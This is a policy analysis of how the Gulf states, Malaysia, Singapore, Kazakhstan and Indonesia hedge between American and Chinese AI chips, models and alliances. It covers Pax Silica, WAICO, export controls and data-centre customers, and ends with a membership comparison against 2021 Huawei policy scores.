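Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) interprets the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. The evidence also supports a narrower reading, that Humain has hedged where it can easily change its mind. It can replace humain-m3 with another model within months, but it has no substitute for Nvidia at the scale it plans. The Commerce Department's November 2025 statement set conditions on security and reporting and did not mention models, so using a Chinese model may not have hurt Humain in Washington.

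*As the US and China form AI blocs* (Chan and Tang, 2026) describes the Saudi purchases as an example of how many countries try to draw on both powers. Humain's offer was still incomplete in November, when its chief executive said its full AI stack would roll out in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). Announcements and approvals are therefore better evidence of what Saudi Arabia wants than of what its ministries and companies use.

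### The argument in Washington

Supporters of the sales see the Emirates as a buyer that the United States won from China. Their best evidence is that G42 gave up Chinese hardware under Biden and accepted American monitoring under Trump. Officials from both administrations have defended working with the company. Helberg told Congress that the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps" whenever the United States raised a concern about China. The July rule also cites the Emirates' help during the war with Iran and their investments in the United States, which the Commerce Department values at more than $1 trillion.

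The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November 2025 approvals as part of a policy of "compute diplomacy", in which access to AI hardware strengthens political ties. Some supporters also argue that a refusal would send the Gulf to Chinese suppliers. That argument is weaker for chips than for networks, because Chinese chipmakers have so few chips to export. The same shortage allowed Washington to ask for a great deal in return, but it chose not to ask the Emirates to remove Huawei from its phone networks or Humain to avoid Chinese models.

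Sceptics point to what G42 did before it changed course. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye described an American intelligence assessment that a base in the Emirates had hosted Chinese military personnel. A former senior official told the outlet, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

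The missile allegation does not concern Nvidia chips, and it predates G42's break with its Chinese suppliers, so it does not show that the company has broken its later promises. But it does expose a limit of the new checks. If the report is right, the leak involved technology that G42 already had, and a system that records who logs in to a cluster would not necessarily have caught it. Monitoring G42 closely also reveals little about other Emirati companies. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by American scholars who visited the country in late 2024, calls the Emirates a critical test case for dealing with countries that try to balance relations with the United States and China.

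Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has attacked the motives behind the July rule and wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. She said Sheikh Tahnoun had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX had used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. These transactions do not prove that any chip has reached China, but they make it harder to take the administration's favourable assessment on trust, because much of the evidence behind it is not public. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, one of the rule's main beneficiaries, has called some of the criticism inaccurate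 and argued that the rule will strengthen AI security.

The rule also gives officials fewer opportunities to raise doubts later. Earlier licences for G42 were contentious partly because it might serve Chinese customers, and each application gave officials a chance to object. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, Freifeld (2026) reports that a former Commerce official told Reuters the new system leaves no room for that debate inside the administration. Freifeld also notes that the Emirates is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control regimes. BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 applications a year, but a single decision can cover 35,000 chips, as G42's approval did in 2025. The next scheduled review for G42 and Core42 is the April 2027 deadline, while government agencies and the eight American companies have no scheduled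 review.

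## Malaysia and Singapore: hosting American chips and Chinese customers

G42 and Humain buy American chips and run them themselves, while Malaysia mostly supplies land, electricity and buildings. Foreign companies fill the buildings with Nvidia servers, and many of their customers are Chinese. Since 2022 Washington has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could still lease them in a Malaysian data centre. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes this combination of American computing and Chinese demand as part of the region's appeal to investors. Singapore handles much of the trade's paperwork and has been more selective about what it accepts from the United States and China.

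### A Huawei system announced and withdrawn

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, launched what she presented as a national AI system. She said Malaysia would be the first country to activate servers built on Huawei's Ascend AI chips "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek would supply a model. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that "the full Chinese stack is here".

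The next day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). On 21 May the trade ministry said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, as The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) reports.

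The project was small and private. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* describes a consortium led by the Malaysian company Skyvast, with $60 million set aside for chips. Teo said the first installation ran on eight Ascend processors, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. The project's standard server holds eight processors, so the system described as national may have been a single server.

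American pressure probably contributed to the withdrawal. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break American export controls, though it later dropped that phrase. Washington was also drafting chip rules for countries it suspected of passing hardware to China, including Malaysia, where Oracle and other American companies were planning large data centres. Malaysia therefore risked losing access to Nvidia chips for the sake of a much smaller Huawei project. But there is no public evidence that an American official asked for the retraction, and a deputy minister may simply have overstated the government's part in a private venture.

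Malaysia's government did not give up the principle of neutrality. A former trade minister has said that this neutrality includes access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*).

### Permits for chips that leave

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI, 2025) announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. Importing the chips requires no licence. The ministry said the measure would stop companies from using Malaysia to get around export controls.

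The legal text is narrower than the announcement because it relies on a "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that an unlisted item will support weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that on a plain reading an exporter with no such suspicion need not notify anyone. The ministry might still demand notice in every case. The directive is also broader than the announcement because it covers powerful chips from any country, so it would apply to Huawei's as well as Nvidia's. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million).

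MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, the same threshold American controls use. The measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, scores nearly 16,000. Malaysia meant the directive as a stopgap while it considered adding AI chips to its regular list of strategic goods. A year later, the chips were still not on the list, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

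Whatever its legal reach, the rule addresses smuggling. A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia never needs to move a chip.

### The trade agreement with Washington

On 26 October 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which the American Presidency Project has published in full. Its technology clauses go much further than the permit rule:

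| Article | What it asks of Malaysia |
|---|---|
| 5.2(1) | "Align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them |
| 5.2(2) | Cooperate, within Malaysian law, towards restricting dealings with companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist |
| 3.3 | Consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that would endanger essential American interests |
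| 3.4 | Refrain from making American companies hand over technology or use a particular technology as a condition of doing business |

The first clause, the broadest, would commit Malaysia to follow controls that the United States adopts alone, although Malaysia has traditionally recognised only multilateral ones. The clause on the Entity List would make another Huawei project awkward, because Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Article 3.4 does not apply to government procurement, so it would not stop a ministry from specifying a Chinese model in its tenders.

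In return, Malaysia gets little certainty about access to chips. The United States "may" consider Malaysian cooperation when administering export controls. Like the Gulf buyers, Malaysia would be making commitments in the hope of favourable licensing, but it has had no equivalent of the July 2026 rule for the Emirates.

The agreement takes effect only after both governments complete their legal procedures. In July 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, was still promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). In November Malaysia was among 14 economies facing proposed new American tariffs, and it planned to seek a 19 percent ceiling in talks until March 2027 (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026). Washington can therefore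 use tariffs as well as chip licences to press Malaysia to comply.

### How much of the boom is Chinese

Data centres attracted nearly $100 billion in investment to Malaysia between 2021 and late 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the government approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2 percent of all approved investment. Johari put the maximum power demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, including approved but unfinished projects. That is more than the roughly 20,000 megawatts that all of Peninsular Malaysia drew at its 2024 peak. Industry estimates put existing capacity at about 1,400 megawatts, or 6 percent of Johari's figure.

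Nobody publishes a full list of the customers, and Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose them. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites industry estimates that about half of the existing capacity serves the Chinese market. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, counts known Chinese owners and tenants and puts the China-linked share above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand, and at 32 percent across Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63 percent.

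Both estimates probably cover data centres of every kind, including those that serve social media and online shopping, so they do not show that Chinese companies use half of Malaysia's AI chips. Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

#### November 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rented space in Malaysian data centres, brought the arrangement under close scrutiny. American investigators were examining whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denied. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the conglomerate YTL. Running chips in Johor for a Chinese customer is different from shipping them to China, and American rules had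 generally allowed it before November 2026.

Malaysia's position changed within two weeks. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry said it was checking whether chips had left the country and that it had cleared no company. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, and Malaysia instructed data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. This instruction is close to what Article 5.2(2) of the unratified trade agreement would require.

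The same month, a new American rule required licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and for large-scale computing services provided to Chinese companies. Johari told operators to comply. His ministry is also considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

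Lenders reacted quickly. Bank executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that delays of up to six months were expected. Garcia Herrero's figures help explain why. American cloud companies often pay for their own buildings, but 84 percent of data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia belongs to owners who rent out space and rely mainly on bank loans. If a bank doubts that the tenants can legally stay, it has reason to doubt that the owner can repay. Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders, so the region would bear part of the loss.

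An industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had also notified suppliers such as Dell that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. Some of that capacity may always have been speculative, because operators had reserved electricity to lock in prices and were prepared to pay a penalty if demand fell short.

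The boom may have been slowing before November. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, which leaves about RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, less than 60 percent of the average for the first two quarters. But approvals are uneven, and the two totals may not use the same definitions.

American companies could take over some of the space. Under the November rule, buyers headquartered in the United States do not need a licence for chips shipped to the region. The United States was also already Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion. Malaysia might then keep much of its industry but lose the mix of customers that made it neutral.

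### Singapore's place in the chip trade

Singapore has little land or power to spare. It paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the demand moved to neighbouring Johor. Many companies instead use Singapore as a place to buy and pay. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia said it shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there. The large share billed to Singapore is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but billing in one country and shipping to another does make it easier to hide the end user.

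Singapore's government says it enforces export controls agreed by many countries but has no legal duty to enforce those the United States imposes alone. Its prosecutors have therefore used ordinary criminal law, charging three men with fraud in early 2025 for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about the final customer. The servers, which may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. A fraud charge lets Singapore prosecute someone for lying to a supplier without adopting the American rule.

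This approach depends on evidence held in other countries. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia all said they wanted to stop diversion, but by November 2026 they had not shared a case file on Megaspeed. Singapore had opened its own investigation into the company in 2025, and that November its authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Malaysia said neither Singapore nor the United States had sent it a formal request about the company.

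### SEA-LION and the move to Qwen

Singapore has also hedged on AI models. AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open-weight models for the region's languages. It started the project because leading Western models had been trained on very little text in those languages. AI Singapore calculated that Southeast Asian text made up about 0.5 percent of the training data for Llama 2, from the American company Meta, compared with 13 percent for the first SEA-LION.

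| SEA-LION version | Starting point | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: AI Singapore trained it from scratch | Late 2023 |
| 2 | Llama 3, from Meta | 2024 |
| 3 | Gemma 2, from Google, and Llama 3.1 | From late 2024 |
| 4 | Gemma 3, from Google | August 2025 |
| 4, Qwen version | Qwen3, from Alibaba | November 2025 |

The first models had only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters because training from scratch is expensive. Starting with the second version, AI Singapore instead took existing open-weight models and trained them further on regional text, the same approach used for humain-m3.

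With this method, the choice of starting model matters because a model that already handles several of the region's languages needs less correction. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, which gave AI Singapore a stronger multilingual base. AI Singapore then trained the 32-billion-parameter version on about 100 billion tokens in seven languages: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Compressed versions can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which suits small companies that cannot rent many Nvidia chips.

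On release, the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages and cultural knowledge that AI Singapore helped to create. Larger models could still do better, so the ranking is evidence that the model performs well for its size, but not that Qwen is the best starting point for every language or task.

AI Singapore kept its version built on the American model Gemma when it released the one built on the Chinese model Qwen, though many accounts described the release as Singapore dropping American models for a Chinese one. It has changed its base model three times in about two years, which shows how easy it is to switch base models. Alibaba worked with AI Singapore on the Qwen version, so the two had a closer relationship than if AI Singapore had only downloaded the model.

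### Can the region keep hedging?

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, surveys Southeast Asian officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists every year. In 2024 only 8 percent said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) should choose between the United States and China. When respondents had to pick one, China led by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent. In 2025 the United States led by 52.3 percent to 47.7 percent. National differences were much larger. In 2025 about 71 percent of Malaysian respondents chose China, while 86 percent of Filipino respondents chose the United States. The survey does not represent the general public, and a forced choice is weak evidence of which chips or models a company would buy.

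Analysts disagree about what will happen if Southeast Asia refuses to choose a side. Lee (2026), in *China’s Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a Hudson Institute memo sponsored by Google, argues that most governments in the region try to get as much as they can from whatever order emerges. Lee sorts them by their control over AI policy. Singapore has strong control and works with Chinese companies only where the project does not tie it to them. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines and Brunei have moderate control, and Lee expects the prospect of quick benefits to draw them towards Chinese suppliers even where American technology is better. Google sells competing products in the region, but the SEA-LION case gives the argument some support, since a buyer with plenty of alternatives chose a Chinese model for its usefulness.

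In *US-China AI Competition* (2025), a commentary for the ISEAS website Fulcrum, Ryan Hass of Brookings warns that heavy American pressure could push countries towards Chinese AI. That is plausible for models but, as in the Gulf, less so for chips. Garcia Herrero reports that leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai that operators may turn to Chinese chips but that these need time to mature.

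Wong and colleagues argued in September 2026 that ASEAN states can draw on both ecosystems "to a surprising degree". Two months later, Washington required licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does most damage to Malaysia's kind of hedging, which depended on renting American chips to Chinese customers and so needed Washington's permission. Singapore is less exposed because it took its models from several countries, and no American licence governs the use of Alibaba's published weights.

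Even Singapore may have less room to work with both sides in diplomacy. It belongs to Pax Silica and has expressed interest in joining WAICO. In January 2026 Helberg, the State Department official, said he was not looking for a "purity test". Washington later drafted a letter warning its partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Reuters, which could not get the State Department to comment. If Washington adopts that position, Singapore will have to decide whether joining WAICO is worth the risk to its standing in Pax Silica.

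Some limits would remain even if Washington relaxed its licensing. Coal and gas generate roughly 70 percent of the electricity in ASEAN's six largest data-centre markets, and Indonesia suffered blackouts in mid-2026. Wong and colleagues also report that Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Adapting and testing models takes more specialists than hosting data centres, so the shortage makes it harder for Malaysia to follow Singapore's approach. Cambodia and Laos have even fewer specialists, and Wong and colleagues consider hedging much less urgent for them than building basic capacity.

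## Kazakhstan and Indonesia: joining rival AI organisations

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica, the American framework, and WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation. It joined the first in late June 2026 and the second on 16 July. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, was still deciding in October whether to join WAICO as well. Indonesia joined only WAICO, although its government also wants American technology. Neither organisation sells chips or models, but members get closer ties with one of the two main suppliers. Kazakhstan's case suggests that they may also get awkward questions from the other.

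### Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces the text, in which the signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The declaration is not legally binding.

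By August 2026, 25 countries had signed Pax Silica, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank. An earlier count of 24 left out Italy, which signed on 31 July. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts the European Union and Taiwan as part of the grouping. India was absent at first, and opposition politicians there asked why Washington had left out a country with a growing chip industry. India signed on 20 February 2026.

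The members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, they get access to shared investment opportunities in return for joint projects and coordinated export controls. A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, has 35 signatories and lighter obligations. The signatories commit to favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

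The Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April 2026, shows what a member can gain and what the United States may ask for. The two governments plan a 4,000-acre industrial hub north of Manila for chipmaking and other electronics. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the hub said Manila had refused a US request for the hub to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg, who leads Pax Silica for the State Department, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

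Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its loose form also helps Washington, because countries can join quickly without a vote in parliament.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

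Nine more countries joined within about a month, bringing the total to 38. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight of them: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, and the Foreign Ministry still counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that few if any other signatories had done so. He also said China would work to get the organisation physically running.

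On paper, WAICO has more legal weight than Pax Silica because it rests on an agreement that governments ratify. Its published aims include technological exchanges, joint research and more equal access to AI, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). These aims are broad and do not oblige anyone to buy or avoid particular products. The most concrete offer came from President Xi Jinping, who promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

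WAICO also appeals to governments that dislike outside conditions. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the organisation's doctrine to "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country should choose its own path in AI without interference. China set out this idea in a position paper for a UN meeting in July.

Most members have little AI capacity. Malaysia, Brazil and Russia are the only founders besides China in the top 30 of the Global AI Index, at 24th, 25th and 29th, according to The Asset's *Five ASEAN countries join China-led AI group*. Members that want advanced chips or models from within the organisation will therefore have to get them from China. Pax Silica has several strong suppliers, including Japan and South Korea.

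### Kazakhstan signs both

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, large reserves of the minerals that chipmakers need, and cheap electricity for data centres. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 for the country to join Pax Silica. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced nine new parties at the summit there on 25 June. Helberg welcomed Kazakhstan as the first member from Central Asia. Three weeks later Madiyev was in Shanghai for the WAICO signing.

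The government had commercial reasons for both trips. Earlier in 2026 it signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build what it calls a "data center valley". Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, Chan and Tang report. Xi met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme. The two sums are hard to compare because the first is a ceiling on future spending, while the second covers a single year of Chinese investment of every kind, of which AI may be a small part. Nvidia also may not provide the money for the data center deal.

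Kazakhstan's location was another reason to join WAICO. Four of its five neighbours (China, Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan) were founding members, so staying out would have been conspicuous. Finland bought Soviet reactors partly because it could not risk a quarrel with a powerful neighbour, and Kazakhstan has a similar reason to stay on good terms with both Russia and China. The government also hopes to have a voice in AI standards through the organisation.

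"We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now affiliated with Harvard, told Chan and Tang. She also said the country was in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan is probably most exposed through the data-centre project, which would need repeated deliveries of advanced American chips. Washington can delay or refuse those deliveries, and Chinese companies have too few chips to replace them at that scale.

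Kazakhstan has some leverage in return. During the tariff war, China used its near-monopoly on some critical minerals against the United States, which made other suppliers more valuable to Washington. Expelling a mineral-rich member to punish it for hedging would weaken one of the supply chains that Pax Silica exists to secure. Kazakhstan's position resembles Finland's in the 1960s more than India's in the 1980s, since the sellers want something from it besides money.

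### Indonesia wants "the best system"

Indonesia was a founding member of WAICO and has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, told reporters in Hong Kong that the country "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system. Like Kazakhstan, Indonesia has something to sell, in its case nickel and copper. American companies, including Microsoft, have invested in its cloud and AI infrastructure, and in 2021 it used Huawei's 5G equipment without restrictions.

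Indonesia's choice was common in Southeast Asia. Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar also joined WAICO at the start, and Brunei and Vietnam followed. Only Singapore and the Philippines in the region belong to Pax Silica. ASEAN has no common position on either body, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), so Indonesia did not have to go against a regional position.

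Indonesia has less to lose than Kazakhstan because it has no place in Pax Silica for Washington to threaten. It can keep buying American cloud services and applying for chips under the ordinary rules. American interest also gives it some protection, since Indonesia is one of the "swing states" that IFP wants Washington to court. If Washington stopped Indonesian ministries from buying American AI because Indonesia had joined a Chinese-led body, it would hand the market to China.

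Because Indonesia has stayed outside Pax Silica, it has no say in what the members agree. If they coordinate export controls more closely, Indonesian buyers will have to accept the result.

### A draft letter and a public warning

In mid-August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose sides. Kazakhstan's double membership had caused alarm in Washington. The draft described signing the statement as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It also contained the line about being "part of everything", which gave Singapore reason to worry too. The draft did not name China.

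The letter would have asked for something the declaration does not contain. Pax Silica has no binding rule against joining WAICO, so Kazakhstan broke no rule by doing so. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first. There is still no public evidence that the department sent it.

The department later put a similar position on record. In a statement that Chan and Tang reported in October, it said a country could not be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. That is much stricter than Helberg's remark in January that he was not looking for a "purity test". But the word "substantively" leaves room for a government to argue that it attends WAICO meetings and sends people on training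 courses without sharing China's vision. The department named no penalty and set no deadline.

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", and that major countries should not own the technology. China also says it opposes forcing countries to take sides, according to 蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings says the two powers differ in tone because Washington already has a network of allies, whereas Beijing has to build a coalition and so has reason to welcome countries that also work with the Americans. China loses little by this openness, because it still gains when a Pax Silica member joins WAICO.

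Since October, Washington has begun to cooperate more closely with a smaller group. In mid-November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

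Kazakhstan is missing from that list, but so are Germany, Sweden and every other country that joined after February. The ten listed countries are the first ten signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, so Kazakhstan may be absent because of when it joined, not as a punishment. Singapore signed while it was considering WAICO, which suggests that interest in the Chinese organisation did not by itself disqualify a country.

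### The 2021 Huawei scores against 2026 membership

Christie and colleagues scored 70 states' positions on Huawei in 2021, from 1 (full use) to 4 (full ban). These scores offer a rough test of whether countries have stayed on the same side. The table compares the scores with the two membership lists, assuming that states scoring 1 or 2 would join WAICO and states scoring 3 or 4 would join Pax Silica. This comparison is an inference from public lists, not a published finding.

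| 2021 score | Pax Silica only | WAICO only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full use (18 states) | 4: Argentina, Philippines, Qatar, UAE | 6: Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Oman, Russia, South Africa | 1: Kazakhstan | 7 |
| 2, open approach (23) | 2: Chile, South Korea | 6: Algeria, Brazil, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Pakistan | 0 | 15 |
| 3, restrictions (23) | 9: Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Singapore | 2: Malaysia, Vietnam | 0 | 12 |
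| 4, full ban (6) | 4: Australia, Britain, Japan, Sweden | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 70 | 19 | 14 | 1 | 36 |

The table leaves the Netherlands out of Pax Silica because the country takes part but has not signed. Fudan University does not name one late WAICO member, and identifying it could also change an entry.

The rule correctly classifies 25 of the 33 states that joined exactly one organisation, or 76 percent. Guessing Pax Silica every time would have been right for 19, or 58 percent. If the scores were unrelated to membership, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 400 tries. This calculation overstates the evidence for the rule because it treats the states as independent, when allies and neighbours often make the same choice. Russia, Iran and Cuba had no realistic prospect of joining an American grouping, and without them the rule correctly classifies 22 of 30.

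The rule works better for countries that resisted Huawei than for those that accepted it. Among states that joined one organisation, 13 of the 15 restrictive states joined Pax Silica, while only 12 of the 18 accepting states joined WAICO. More than half of the sample joined neither, so the rule correctly predicts the membership of only 25 of the 70 states. However, 14 of the non-joiners are EU countries, and the EU itself has joined Pax Silica. Counting all 14 as Pax Silica members makes the rule correct for 36 of 47 joiners, almost the same share as the 25 of 33 without them.

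#### The eight exceptions

Two exceptions, Vietnam and Malaysia, are restrictive states that joined WAICO. Vietnam has since moved towards Chinese 5G suppliers, so the rule would probably hold for it today. Malaysia is harder to explain. It signed a trade agreement that would commit it to follow American export controls, and less than nine months later it became a founding member of WAICO. Its government evidently considers the agreement and membership compatible.

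The other six states accepted Huawei and then joined Pax Silica. A likely reason is that joining required little of them. Excluding Huawei could mean replacing thousands of base stations, but signing the Pax Silica Declaration does not require a state to remove anything. The Emirates joined while its mobile networks still contained Huawei equipment.

The framework also covers industries that did not affect the choice of 5G supplier. South Korea is one of the main producers of memory chips, Argentina and Chile mine lithium, and the Philippines mines nickel. Argentina and the Philippines have also elected presidents since 2021 who are closer to Washington than their predecessors.

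Gulf countries with a shared past have made different choices. The five Gulf monarchies in the sample all scored 1 in 2021, but five years later Qatar and the Emirates are in Pax Silica, Oman is in WAICO, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are in neither.

### What membership does not prove about purchases

Foreign ministries and AI ministers sign declarations, but hospitals, banks, telecoms operators and universities buy most of the technology. Neither organisation requires these buyers to choose a particular supplier. Abu Dhabi's K2 Think and one version of Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Alibaba's Qwen, although the United Arab Emirates and Singapore belong to Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia, which belongs to neither organisation, has bought Nvidia chips and commissioned a Chinese-made model.

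Membership has not determined access to American hardware either. When Nvidia reportedly paused server shipments to Southeast Asia in November, the pause covered Singapore, a member of Pax Silica; Malaysia and Indonesia, members of WAICO; and Thailand, which is in neither. All four have data-centre markets with many Chinese customers.

Chinese finance for AI also extends well beyond WAICO's members. AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, has found official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, about twice the number of WAICO members. Nigeria and Ghana, which are among the largest recipients, are not known to be members. AidData counts funding, not which models the projects use, so a Chinese-funded project may run partly on American technology.

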